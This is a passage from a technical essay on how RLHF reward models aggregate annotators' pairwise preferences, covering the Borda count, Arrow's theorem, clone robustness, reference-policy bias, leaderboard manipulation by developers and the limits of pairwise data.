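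Almost everyone would agree that correcting one wrong date improves a long answer, but the correction may barely change the answer's embedding. Training mostly on comparisons between very different answers does little to make a model fit such a small difference. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test of reward models, includes a related task in which the model must find the one response out of four that obeys a precise instruction, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. Its developers trained Bradley-Terry models from different combinations of starting model and data, and the best model from each combination scored no higher than 45% on this task, where guessing would give 25%. Neglect of small differences could explain these scores, but the models might instead have had too few examples of such instructions.

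Developers can check for the problem by collecting several labels on pairs with short difference vectors and seeing whether the reward model gets the unanimous pairs wrong more often than it does unanimous pairs with long vectors. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest examining the normalised differences for over-represented directions, then reweighting the comparisons or collecting more. The worst-case theorems are best read as a reason to run such checks. They show that a good overall fit does not guarantee the right order on pairs where everyone agrees, but they do not estimate how often the order is wrong.

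### The pretrained starting point

There is much stronger evidence that unequal treatment in ordinary training comes from another source, the language model from which a reward model starts. Pretraining has already determined which responses have similar embeddings, and it influences the scores of responses that annotators never compared.

*RewardBench 2* trained 120 reward models, varying the starting model, the preference data and the training settings. The table gives the best result for three starting models on the same combined preference data.

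| Starting model | Maths | Safety | Average of six areas |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 71.6 | 79.8 | 73.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 61.7 | 89.6 | 72.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 57.9 | 89.8 | 68.2 |

The Qwen and Llama reward models have almost the same average score, but Qwen's is ten points better at maths and Llama's is ten points better at safety. Some of the difference may come from the training settings, since each row shows the best of several runs.

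In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) looked for differences in values among ten leading public reward models. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every word in each model's vocabulary as an answer. Models built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love", more than those built on Meta's Llama, which gave relatively more weight to words about individual achievement and freedom. On average, five of the ten highest-scoring words for Gemma-based models concerned relationships and none concerned achievement. For Llama-based models, 3.7 concerned relationships and 2.3 concerned achievement.

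Public reward models differ in many ways, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own from different starting models, using the same preference data and settings for each. The gap between Llama and Gemma was widest at the start of training. With about 77,000 comparisons, it narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Training on roughly 100,000 comparisons from a different dataset largely removed it. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen leaned even further towards relationships than Gemma's, and they still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons.

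Before any reward training, the starting models showed the same leaning in the probabilities they gave to the words. This makes pretraining a convincing explanation for the difference. However, the tests were limited to one-word answers, and the models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves were small, with two to three billion parameters.

Preference datasets contain few comparisons of "love" with "freedom" as one-word answers, so the annotators had expressed little or no view for training to overrule. A neutral rule would leave such words tied, but here pretraining breaks the tie. Developers want this kind of generalisation when the starting model is better at mathematics. It is harder to defend on a question of values, because two developers who hire the same annotators can get different answers by choosing different starting models, and neither answer comes from the annotators.

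### The reference policy

Even a perfectly neutral reward would not lead to neutral behaviour, because swapping two responses' votes swaps their multipliers $e^{\beta r}$ but not their probabilities under the starting model (the reference policy).

Suppose the reference policy produces A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each, and let $\beta = 10$. With the rewards learned from the 114 annotators' comparisons, the trained model produces B, the Borda winner, 57% of the time. If A and B swap votes, A becomes the Borda winner and the trained model produces it 92% of the time. The same votes give A a much higher probability because the reference policy already favored it.

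*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes this as a bias in the method itself, measured against a model that gives each response as often as annotators prefer it. If 70% of annotators prefer one of two responses and the reference policy gives it 20% of the time, training with $\beta = 1$ raises that share only to 37%. Replacing the KL divergence with other measures of drift from the same family doesn't remove the bias, because they all measure drift from the same reference policy.

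Matching the annotators' percentages is a debatable goal, because a developer may want the better response nearly every time. The reference policy also keeps the model away from garbled text that the reward model might score too highly, and nobody wants such text treated equally. Maura-Rivero and colleagues object that nobody chose the starting model for its values. This objection is strongest when the responses are equally fluent but differ in viewpoint. In the extreme case, which the same paper calls preference collapse, the reference policy never gives a certain response, and that response's probability stays at zero even if every annotator prefers it.

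## Adding, removing and duplicating responses

If annotators had compared only A and B, training would have put A ahead by 0.035 points, because 58 of the 114 annotators prefer it. With C in the training data, B leads by 0.141 points, even though nobody's opinion of A or B has changed. Unlike the failures of neutrality above, this reversal occurs even when training can give each response any score.

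### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

The axiom of independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the group's ranking of A and B to depend only on how each annotator ranks A against B. The Borda count violates it even when the list of responses stays the same. Suppose the 14 annotators who rank BCA switch to BAC. They still prefer B to A, but A now beats C by 72 to 42, so A's Borda total rises from 116 to 130 and passes B's, which stays at 128.

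Those 14 annotators matter because they originally placed C between B and A, so each gave B a lead of two points over A. An annotator who ranks A and B next to each other gives the upper one a lead of only one point. Of these annotators, 58 put A directly above B and 42 put B directly above A, so B's total lead over A is 42 + 2 × 14 − 58 = 12 points.

This double weight depends on which responses the developers chose to include. If they had added a response that A's 58 supporters place between A and B, those 58 votes would have counted double instead. This weakens the best defence of Borda, which is that someone who ranks C between B and A deserves the double weight because they may care more about the difference between A and B.

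Kenneth Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem shows that, with at least three responses, any rule that always returns a ranking, respects unanimous preferences and satisfies independence must always copy the same annotator's ranking, whatever the others think. Bradley-Terry training with free scores and a balanced design always returns a ranking and respects unanimity, but it doesn't always copy one annotator, so it must violate independence.

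The violation happens only during training. A finished reward model reads the prompt and one response at a time, so its ranking of A and B never depends on a third response, C. The same holds for the ideal language model trained on those rewards. Its ratio of A's probability to B's is the original ratio multiplied by $e^{\beta(r_A - r_B)}$, which doesn't involve C. A developer who tests a finished reward model by adding and removing candidates will therefore see no violation. To detect it, the developer has to change the training data and retrain.

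### How common C has to be

As the example of training in rounds showed, A gets a higher reward than B once C makes up less than 1/15 of the responses. The threshold comes from the Borda scores. With $d_A$, $d_B$ and $d_C$ again as the probabilities of drawing each response, and a self-comparison as half a win, they are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Borda}(A) &= \tfrac{57}{114}\,d_A + \tfrac{58}{114}\,d_B + \tfrac{58}{114}\,d_C,\\
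\text{Borda}(B) &= \tfrac{56}{114}\,d_A + \tfrac{57}{114}\,d_B + \tfrac{72}{114}\,d_C.
\end{aligned}
$$

Since the three probabilities add up to one, A's score minus B's is $(1 - 15\,d_C)/114$, which is positive when $d_C < 1/15$. C's share matters because of the same 14 annotators as before, whose votes explain why B beats C with 72 votes while A beats C with only 58. How the remaining probability is split between A and B does not affect which of them leads.

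The table gives the fitted rewards when A and B are equally common.

| C's share of responses | Lead of A over B | Higher reward |
|---:|---:|:---:|
| 1/2 | −0.231 | B |
| 1/3 | −0.141 | B |
| 1/5 | −0.070 | B |
| 1/15 | 0 | Tie |
| Almost 0 | 0.035 | A |

Developers usually sample the responses from a language model, so C's share depends on how often that model produces C. Two developers could hire the same 114 annotators and train reward models that rank A and B in opposite orders if one developer's language model produces C 10% of the time and the other's produces it 5% of the time.

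### Rankings on every subset

Saari studied how inconsistent a rule's rankings can become when alternatives drop out. A set of $n$ alternatives has $2^n - (n+1)$ subsets with at least two members, which is 4 subsets for three alternatives and 57 for six. Suppose each subset is assigned a positional rule and an arbitrary ranking of its members, with no regard for consistency between subsets. In the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Voting paradoxes* article, Saari reports that for almost all choices of rules, some set of voters with ordinary complete rankings produces all of these subset rankings.

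In Borda's example from 1770, removing any one candidate reverses the plurality order of the other two. Five voters rank ACB, four rank BCA and three rank CBA, so plurality gives the order A, B, C. B beats A by 7 to 5 without C, C beats A by 7 to 5 without B, and C beats B by 8 to 4 without A. According to *Scoring rules over subsets of alternatives*, Fishburn showed in 1981 that there are always examples in which removing any candidate reverses the ranking of the rest. Saari generalised the result in 1988, with the Borda count among the few exceptions.

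The Borda count allows the fewest inconsistencies of any positional rule. If the Borda count can produce a list of rankings, one for each subset of the alternatives, so can any other choice of positional rules. With three alternatives and no ties, there are 6 possible rankings of all three and 8 possible sets of pairwise results, which makes 48 lists. Plurality allows all 48, while Borda allows 30, because its winner cannot lose both direct comparisons and its last-placed alternative cannot win both. Saari found that with six alternatives, plurality allows more than $10^{50}$ times as many lists as Borda.

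That ratio gives every possible list equal weight, even one that requires a very unusual electorate, so plurality need not be $10^{50}$ times less reliable in practice. The comparison also covers only positional rules. Majority comparison never changes the order of two responses when a third is removed, although it may produce a cycle instead of a ranking.

This limits how useful Saari's result is to reward-model developers. Pairwise tallies are enough to run only Borda and its mirror image, so developers couldn't have used most of the rules that Borda beats. The result is a good reason to prefer Borda to plurality, but it doesn't refute the view that A should have won.

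### Near-duplicates

Adding a response can change the rewards even if it repeats an idea already in the data. Halpern and colleagues explain that a language model concentrates its probability on a few kinds of answer to each prompt, so a sample contains many versions of the same answer that differ in wording, order or length. The number of versions in the training data depends on sampling and filtering as well as on what annotators like. Developers can merge exact copies before training, but paraphrases are harder to detect.

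Voting theorists have studied a version of this problem since Tideman introduced independence of clones in 1987. Clones are candidates that every voter ranks next to each other. The axiom requires that removing a clone not change the result, except that another clone may win if the removed one was the winner. Instant runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices, satisfies this axiom, but Borda doesn't.

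Even rules that pass Tideman's test can fail when the clones are slightly imperfect. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, proves that with four or more candidates, instant runoff and two other well-known rules that pass the test lose their guarantee however few voters separate the two clones. In real votes from Scottish local elections, figure-skating scores and small deliberation experiments, however, the closer two candidates were to being clones, the less often removing one of them changed the winner.

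For reward models, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, define robustness in terms of a distance between responses, such as the distance between their embeddings. Training is robust to approximate clones if, for every tolerance $\delta > 0$, there is a distance $\varepsilon > 0$ such that adding a response $x'$ within $\varepsilon$ of an existing response $x$

- gives $x$ and $x'$ rewards that differ by at most $\delta$, and
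- changes the reward of every existing response by at most $\delta$.

This is stricter than Tideman's axiom because it constrains all the rewards, not only which response wins. The definition assumes that training uses the exact win shares, so random variation in which annotators are sampled has no effect.

Procaccia and colleagues use three groups of annotators to prove that Bradley-Terry training fails. Forty percent rank the responses $a, b, c$, thirty percent rank them $c, a, b$, and thirty percent rank them $b, c, a$. Annotators make some random errors. When two responses are adjacent in their ranking, they pick the higher one 91% of the time. The table shows the win share of each row against each column, with the totals before and after adding an exact copy of $c$ to the data.

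| Response | Against $a$ | Against $b$ | Against $c$ | Total | Total with copy of $c$ |
|:---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $a$ | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| $b$ | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| $c$ | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 1.91 |

The copy is one more opponent that $b$ usually beats and $a$ usually loses to, so $b$ overtakes $a$. Without a penalty on large scores, $a$'s lead of 0.12 points turns into a lead of 0.10 for $b$. So at least one of their rewards must have moved by a fixed amount, even though the copy is at distance zero from the original. If the tolerance is smaller than that amount, no $\varepsilon$ is small enough to keep the change in rewards within it.

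Like unequal comparison counts, exact copies of a response can change the rewards only if the Bradley-Terry formula cannot fit the win shares exactly. In the running example, extra copies of C increase B's lead. Copies of A help A. Copies of B also help A, because A beats each of them by 58 to 56 while B only ties with them. With a single C in the data, A overtakes B once there are more than 14 copies of A and B in total.

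### Weighting responses by how unusual they are

Procaccia and colleagues repair the loss by giving crowded responses less weight. Take the whole space of possible responses, assign each point to the nearest response in the training data, and let $w_i$ be the fraction of the space assigned to response $i$. The weighted loss is

$$
-\sum_{i,j} w_i w_j\, p_{ij} \log \sigma(r_i - r_j) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i w_i r_i^2 .
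$$

Suppose the space is a unit square and the data contain responses at three corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), with weights 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If a near-duplicate of the third response is added at (0.9, 1), it gets a weight of 0.395 and the original's weight drops to 0.025. The other two weights fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. Annotators treat the two near-duplicates almost alike, so it hardly matters how the weight is divided between them.

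Weighted training ranks responses by their weighted average win share, $\sum_j w_j p_{ij}$. In the example with the copied response, $c$ and its copy would share one response's weight, and $a$ would still rank first. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted loss is robust in general if each annotator's reward changes only gradually with distance.

That condition rules out annotators who reliably notice small differences. Suppose the 114 annotators also judge A′, a version of A with one typo, and all of them rank it just below A. If they compare every pair equally often, ordinary training counts these wins:

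| Response | Wins without A′ | Wins with A′ |
|:---:|---:|---:|
| A | 116 | 230 |
| B | 128 | 184 |
| C | 98 | 154 |
| A′ | Not in the data | 116 |

The typo gives A 114 easy wins and lifts it from second place to first. A′ comes last, although a majority prefers it to both B and C. The weighted loss produces the same order. If A and A′ share a third of the weight equally, the weighted win shares are 58.9% for A, 54.1% for B, 45.3% for C and 42.3% for A′. Whether the guarantee applies therefore depends on whether annotators see responses that lie close together as similar, which a single wrong date can prevent.

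The choice of distance affects the ranking even when there are no duplicates. The weights play the same role as the probabilities $d_A$, $d_B$ and $d_C$ above, so A beats B whenever C's weight is below 1/15. Suppose an embedding places every response on a line from 0 to 1, and each response's weight is the share of the line closest to it. If A, B and C are at 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, each has a weight of one third and B wins. If another embedding puts them at 0.2, 0.9 and 1, C's weight is only 5% and A wins. Halpern and colleagues make the general point that the weighted loss replaces finding duplicates with deciding which responses count as close.

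Procaccia and colleagues tested both losses on one prompt, "Describe Paris". OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With ordinary training, romance had the highest average reward on the original data, but art did after near-duplicates were added. With the weighted loss, the averages hardly changed. Each description appeared in only one comparison, which is closer to real practice than the theorem's setting. But Procaccia and colleagues designed the data to expose the problem, and they caution that the test doesn't show how often near-duplicates distort real reward models.

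Another option is to replace single scores with maximal lotteries, which choose among responses at random. Exact copies don't affect these lotteries, but near-copies still can.

### Strategic entry on leaderboards

People don't normally add responses to a reward model's training data to help a response they favour. But leaderboards such as Arena use the same Bradley-Terry fit, and developers who want to rank highly choose which models to enter.

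Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tested what they call strategic nomination on more than 100,000 public Arena votes covering 55 models. To promote a target model, they looked for a model that the target beats more easily than the target's rivals do, and added as many as ten copies of it with the same recorded results. Most gains were between one and seven places, and the largest was 15, from 19th to 4th. Models just below a tight cluster of competitors were the easiest to promote.

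Fleisig and colleagues simulated the attack on old votes and did not try it on a live leaderboard. They expect manipulation to take more effort on Arena's main text leaderboard, which has more than five million votes. They also found signs that ordinary entries already have a similar effect. Including or excluding one family of models, such as Anthropic's Claude, moved other models by up to four places relative to one another. Removing the same number of votes at random explained some of these shifts, but not all.

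Developers can also gain by entering several copies or variants of their own model and publishing only the best score, which will tend to be a lucky one. In the test mentioned earlier from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), two identical copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Singh and colleagues also counted 27 private variants that Meta tested in the lead-up to releasing Llama 4.

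Arena replied that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlapped, so their scores did not really differ. That is true, but a developer can still benefit from differences caused by noise. The size of the benefit is less certain. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena objected that the simulation's spread of scores was arbitrary, and estimated the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive.

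Hays and colleagues studied copies that all stay on the public leaderboard. In simulations based on Arena's scores from January 2026, some models gained seven or more places from a single copy, and the gains were larger on leaderboards with fewer votes per pair. Their remedy requires developers to rank their own models, and no model can then score higher than one its developer ranked above it. This removes the second chance at a lucky score that a copy would otherwise provide, because the developer has to rank the copies without knowing which one the votes will favour.

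This remedy addresses luck, but not the effect new entries have by changing the mix of opponents. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* policy of April 2026, developers may still test several variants before release, but the released model's score stays preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Arena also reweights votes to correct for how often it samples each model. Neither measure seems to address strategic nomination, because each added entry still counts as another opponent.

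Fleisig and colleagues propose giving more weight to wins by highly ranked models, which resembles a Borda count that awards 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on instead of equally spaced points. In their data, this cut the largest possible gain from 15 places to 8 but slightly raised the average gain, from 2.74 places to 2.81. They note that two Pacific island states have used these counts in elections, the ordinary Borda count in Kiribati and the fractional version in Nauru. Researchers have documented strategic nomination in Kiribati, which uses the ordinary count for some elections, but the same tactics appear to be much less effective in Nauru.

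## Different populations that produce the same reward

Adding a response can change the rewards even if nobody's opinion has changed, and populations with very different opinions can produce exactly the same rewards. Some of the difference between these populations is lost before training begins, because the dataset records only choices between two responses.

### What pairwise data leave out

Suppose that 57 of the 114 annotators rank the responses ABC and the other 57 rank them CBA. Every direct comparison is then a 57 to 57 tie. The comparisons are also tied if 19 annotators hold each of the six possible rankings. Bradley-Terry training gives A, B and C equal rewards in both cases, even though nobody in the polarised population ranks B first or last, while each response in the evenly spread population has 38 first places and 38 last places.

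The two profiles differ only in their Reversal component, the part made of opposite rankings that cancel in every direct comparison. Subtracting 19 copies of B's Reversal vector from the evenly spread profile gives the polarised one.

The running example's vote counts can also come from different populations. In all three populations in this table, A beats both B and C by 58 votes to 56, and B beats C by 72 to 42.

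| Ranking | Running example | Reversal part removed | C never first |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|
| ABC | 33 | 27 | 16 |
| ACB | 0 | 12 | 42 |
| CAB | 25 | 19 | 0 |
| CBA | 17 | 11 | 0 |
| BCA | 14 | 26 | 56 |
| BAC | 25 | 19 | 0 |
| First choices A, B, C | 33, 39, 42 | 39, 45, 30 | 58, 56, 0 |
| Borda points A, B, C | 116, 128, 98 | 116, 128, 98 | 116, 128, 98 |

Plurality picks C in the running example, B when the Reversal part is removed, and A when nobody ranks C first. The rewards are 0.024, 0.165 and −0.189 in all three cases. C's 42 first choices in the running example are the most these comparisons allow, because only 42 annotators prefer C to B, and anyone who ranks C first must be one of them.

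The amount of information lost grows quickly with the number of responses. There are $n!$ possible rankings of $n$ responses, so a population has $n! - 1$ independent ranking shares. Pairwise data contain only $n(n-1)/2$ win shares, and the fitted rewards contain only $n-1$ independent score gaps.

| Responses | Ranking shares | Win shares | Missing from pairwise data | Score gaps |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
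| 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 23 | 6 | 17 | 3 |
| 5 | 119 | 10 | 109 | 4 |
| 10 | 3,628,799 | 45 | 3,628,754 | 9 |

For three responses, the two missing numbers are the Reversal component. Training then drops the cyclic component as well.

A developer with only pairwise data can't compute the plurality result, so paradoxes in which plurality conflicts with Borda never affect the reward. The conflict between A and B remains. Most alternatives to Bradley-Terry also lack the information needed to compute plurality. Halpern and colleagues note that most of the methods in their survey use only the pairwise win shares.

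This does little harm if, as Saari argues, opposite rankings should cancel. But the reward can also fail to show that a response is a compromise. In the polarised population, B is the only response that nobody ranks last, yet its reward is no higher than the others'.

### Noise, division and indifference

Even a single pair can hide very different populations. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, describe the answers to one comparison with three numbers, counting a choice of the first response as +1 and a choice of the second as −1:

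- $\mu$ is the average answer, which is the majority margin as a share of the votes.
- $\tau$ is persistent disagreement, the variance between annotators' own long-run average answers.
- $\alpha$ is the share of answers that would be a tie or a refusal if the interface allowed one.

They prove that anonymous forced choices reveal $\mu$ and nothing else. Any values of the other two fit the data equally well if

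$$0 \le \alpha \le 1-|\mu|, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1-\alpha-\mu^2.$$

An even split could thus come from annotators who all choose at random ($\tau = 0$, $\alpha = 0$), from two fixed camps ($\tau = 1$, $\alpha = 0$), or from people who have no preference and pick only because they have to ($\tau = 0$, $\alpha = 1$). A clearer majority narrows the range of $\tau$ only slightly. For B against C in the running example, $\mu$ is 30/114, and $\tau$ could still be anywhere from 0 to 0.93.

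The right remedy depends on which population produced the reward. More labels will average out noise, but two fixed camps may need different answers, and indifferent annotators may need a better question. Saravanan and colleagues assume that people without a preference choose either answer with equal probability. If they lean towards one side, even $\mu$ mixes preference with habit.

### Why win shares do not reveal average utility

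Complete rankings from every annotator would still not say how much each of them cares. Let an annotator's utility for a response be a number for how much they value it, and suppose each annotator follows the Bradley-Terry formula with their own utilities. Two populations compare responses A and B:

- Everyone values A 0.41 points more than B, so each person picks A 60% of the time.
- Eighty percent value A 1.1 points more and pick it 75% of the time. The other 20% value B 6 points more and almost never pick A.

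A wins 60% of comparisons in both populations. But A's average utility is 0.41 points higher than B's in the population where everyone agrees, and 0.32 points lower in the one where a fifth of the people strongly prefer B. A developer couldn't tell which population produced the data, even with more comparisons.

This happens because the logistic curve flattens. Doubling a utility gap from 3 to 6 points raises the chance of the expected choice only from 95.3% to 99.8%, so making a strong preference stronger has little effect on that chance. If the chance rose linearly with the gap, the average win share would depend only on the average gap. Halpern and colleagues point out that every nonlinear formula has this problem. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons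 without a separate reward model and also follows the Borda count.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average utilities, even from unlimited comparisons. They also show that ordinary training does recover it if each annotator's departures from the average utility are independent across responses and have the same distribution for every response, and that distribution meets a mild regularity condition. These conditions suit careless errors but not their Pell Grant example, where the departures are large for one kind of content and come from one group of students.

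According to the same paper, the Borda count instead measures a response's average percentile across annotators. Each percentile is the response's rank among all the responses by that annotator's own utilities. A response at the bottom of someone's list therefore counts the same whether that person finds it slightly dull or is badly harmed by it. Siththaranjan and colleagues see a case for this as well as against it, since giving full weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Average utility also requires a common scale for different people's feelings, which choices alone don't supply.

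### How much average utility training can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate the worst possible loss. They put every utility between 0 and 1 and let each user choose $x$ over $y$ with probability $\sigma(\eta\,(u(x)-u(y)))$. The number $\eta$ is the sharpness of choices, and a higher value means that people pick the response they value more with greater reliability. Write $\bar u$ for average utility across users. A method's distortion, given unlimited comparisons, is

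$$\max_{\text{populations}} \frac{\text{highest achievable } \bar u}{\bar u \text{ of the method's output}}.$$

A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that users might get half the average utility they could have had. The results depend on the quantity

$$K(\eta) = \frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}.$$

If each user supplies one comparison and there are many responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below $K$. Nash learning, which trains a model to at least tie with any rival model when comparisons are averaged, achieves exactly $K$. Bradley-Terry training without a penalty on drift always gives the Borda winner, and its distortion is at most $K^2$.

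| Sharpness $\eta$ | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Nash learning | Upper limit for Bradley-Terry |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The worst case for Bradley-Terry lies between the values in the last two columns. Gölz and colleagues prove that for large $\eta$ it is at least about $\eta$, which is twice the figure for Nash learning.

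The population behind the lower limit shows why some loss is unavoidable. When $\eta = 5$, about 2.5% of users value one special response at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 97.5% value the special response at 0 and everything else at 0.01. With these shares, users' choices split evenly on every pair of responses. The special response has an average utility of about 0.025, compared with 0.010 for each of the others, but the comparisons don't identify it, so a method can only pick it by chance.

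Nash learning does better than Bradley-Terry because it compares its output directly with the best alternative. Let $\ell = (\sigma(\eta)-\tfrac12)/\eta$ be the average slope of the logistic curve between a gap of 0 and a gap of 1. Gölz and colleagues show that $x$'s win share over $y$ exceeds one half by at most

$$\eta\left(\tfrac14\,\bar u(x) - \ell\,\bar u(y)\right).$$

If $x$ is the output of Nash learning and $y$ is the best alternative, $x$ wins at least half the time, so this bound can't be negative. The ratio $\bar u(y)/\bar u(x)$ is therefore at most $1/(4\ell) = K$. The Borda winner is only guaranteed to do at least as well as the best response against the pool of sampled responses, and it may lose to the best response more than half the time when the two are compared directly. Comparing them through the pool introduces a second factor of $K$.

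Gölz and colleagues find that the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with $\eta$ when training penalizes drift from the starting model. In their example, nearly all the comparisons involve a popular response $c$, but the starting model almost never produces $c$ and the penalty keeps it rare, so the trained model must in effect choose between $a$ and $b$. Most users slightly prefer $a$ to $b$ but choose $c$ over either. A tiny minority loves $b$, which is enough for $b$ to beat $c$ more often than $a$ does and so receive the higher reward.

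Oko, Ulichney and colleagues respond in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the distribution of the compared responses and that of the starting model's responses. When the two distributions match, the distortion of RLHF with clipped rewards grows only in proportion to $\eta$, the best possible rate up to a constant. When they differ, in a representative case, it grows roughly as $\eta B$, where $B$ bounds the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions. The exponential result therefore mainly concerns developers who reuse comparisons of some other model's responses. Haghtalab is an author of both papers.

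All these figures are for the worst possible population. They don't estimate the loss among real annotators, whose sharpness on a 0 to 1 scale is unknown.

### Contested pairs in trained reward models

A reward model can at least try to represent disagreement. In the distributional preference learning of Siththaranjan and colleagues, the model gives each response a range of possible scores. One version outputs a mean $m$ and a standard deviation $s$, and predicts that $a$ beats $b$ with probability

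$$\Phi\left(\frac{m_a - m_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version, called categorical, outputs a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores.

With anonymous comparisons, the spread of a response's scores can be inferred only from its results against many other responses. A response that half the annotators love and half hate wins about half its comparisons against both good and bad responses, and a large $s$ fits that pattern. But if every pair is evenly split, as in the polarised population of 57 and 57, equal means fit perfectly with any spreads. The method also treats the scores of two responses as independent, although one person's opinions of them may be closely linked.

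Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. Merging the two sets of labels hides which criterion applied to each comparison. The responses explained 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and only 0.53 for the merged data, so the mean-and-spread version detected the hidden conflict.

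They then tested each reward model on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, and counted how often it scored the harmful answer above a safe one. For the cautious versions, they ranked responses by the bottom 1% of each response's score range instead of its mean.

| Reward model | Labels | Harmful answer preferred | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|:---|:---|---:|---:|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
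| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Merged | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | Merged | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, cautious | Merged | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement comes from ranking answers cautiously. When the two distributional models ranked answers by mean score instead, they put the harmful answer first 30.5% and 32.1% of the time, more often than the standard model did.

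In HH-RLHF, the researchers knew where the conflict lay. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for unplanned disagreement in MultiPref and in HelpSteer2, a set of 12,000 pairs, each rated by three to five people. Annotators preferred opposite responses, at least one of them strongly, on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers read samples of these pairs and judged that most disagreements reflected taste or an ambiguous prompt. Response length was a factor in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, while errors in the responses were a factor in 14% and 24%, respectively.

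Zhang and colleagues found that reward models scored contested pairs much like agreed ones. One model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's combined ratings on a five-point scale, put the two responses 1.57 points apart on average when annotators agreed and 1.22 when they disagreed. Where annotators strongly preferred opposite responses, the gap was 1.34. Part of the reason is that combining labels can turn a three-to-two vote and a five-to-none vote into the same label. Zhang and colleagues also report that training Bradley-Terry models on every individual label made them less confident overall, but the models still scored contested and agreed pairs similarly.

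Zhang and colleagues' own distributional reward models, trained on all the individual labels, were better at telling contested pairs from agreed ones. They improved AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random contested pair above a random agreed one, by 0.16, where guessing gives 0.5. Saravanan and colleagues later showed that when several people each judge a pair once, their labels can't separate settled tastes from chance, which limits what can be concluded from such a detector. Zhang and colleagues' reading of the pairs makes taste the likelier explanation, but asking the same people again would test this directly.

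### What richer feedback would recover

Saravanan and colleagues show how to find $\tau$ by asking annotators the same question twice. The rate at which two different annotators disagree exceeds the rate at which one annotator contradicts themselves by exactly $\tau/2$. On A against B in the running example, two different annotators disagree half the time. If each annotator always repeats their first answer, $\tau$ is 1 and the annotators really are divided, whereas if they contradict themselves half the time, $\tau$ is 0. This method assumes that people have stable tastes and don't just remember their earlier answer. Finding $\alpha$ requires letting annotators abstain.

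Suppose a developer wants to know, with 95% confidence, whether $\tau$ and $\alpha$ for a single pair are above or below some threshold, and both are 0.1 away from it. The paper's guarantee requires about 15,000 repeated judgements and 61,000 ordinary ones. This bound is conservative, but repeats are probably more useful for measuring disagreement across a whole dataset.

Asking each annotator about two different pairs recovers the Reversal component. If their preferences are consistent, an annotator who prefers A to B and B to C must rank the responses ABC. Half the annotators in the polarised population give those two answers, compared with one sixth in the evenly spread one. For three responses, such pairs of answers determine the entire profile. For ten responses, they supply at most 1,035 independent numbers, far fewer than the 3.6 million in the table above, so determining the profile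 requires a further assumption.

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) assumes that utility is linear in a response's features, that every annotator's weights have the same overall size, and that developers can find comparisons in every direction. Under these assumptions, developers can find the response with the highest average utility from one comparison per annotator, and can recover the full distribution of preferences from two. This doesn't contradict the example of the intense 20%, because weights of equal size rule out a group that cares more overall than everyone else.

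Best-of-three choices also work, and different annotators can answer the different questions. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, use the identity

$$P(A \succ B \succ C) = P(B \succ C) - P(B \text{ is best of the three}).$$

In the running example, 72 annotators prefer B to C. Of these, 39 rank B first, so the other 33 must rank ABC. For larger sets of responses, best-of-three choices provably identify the average utilities and the correlations between them if utilities follow a joint normal distribution, up to shifts and rescaling that affect no choice. Pairwise choices can't identify these even under that assumption.

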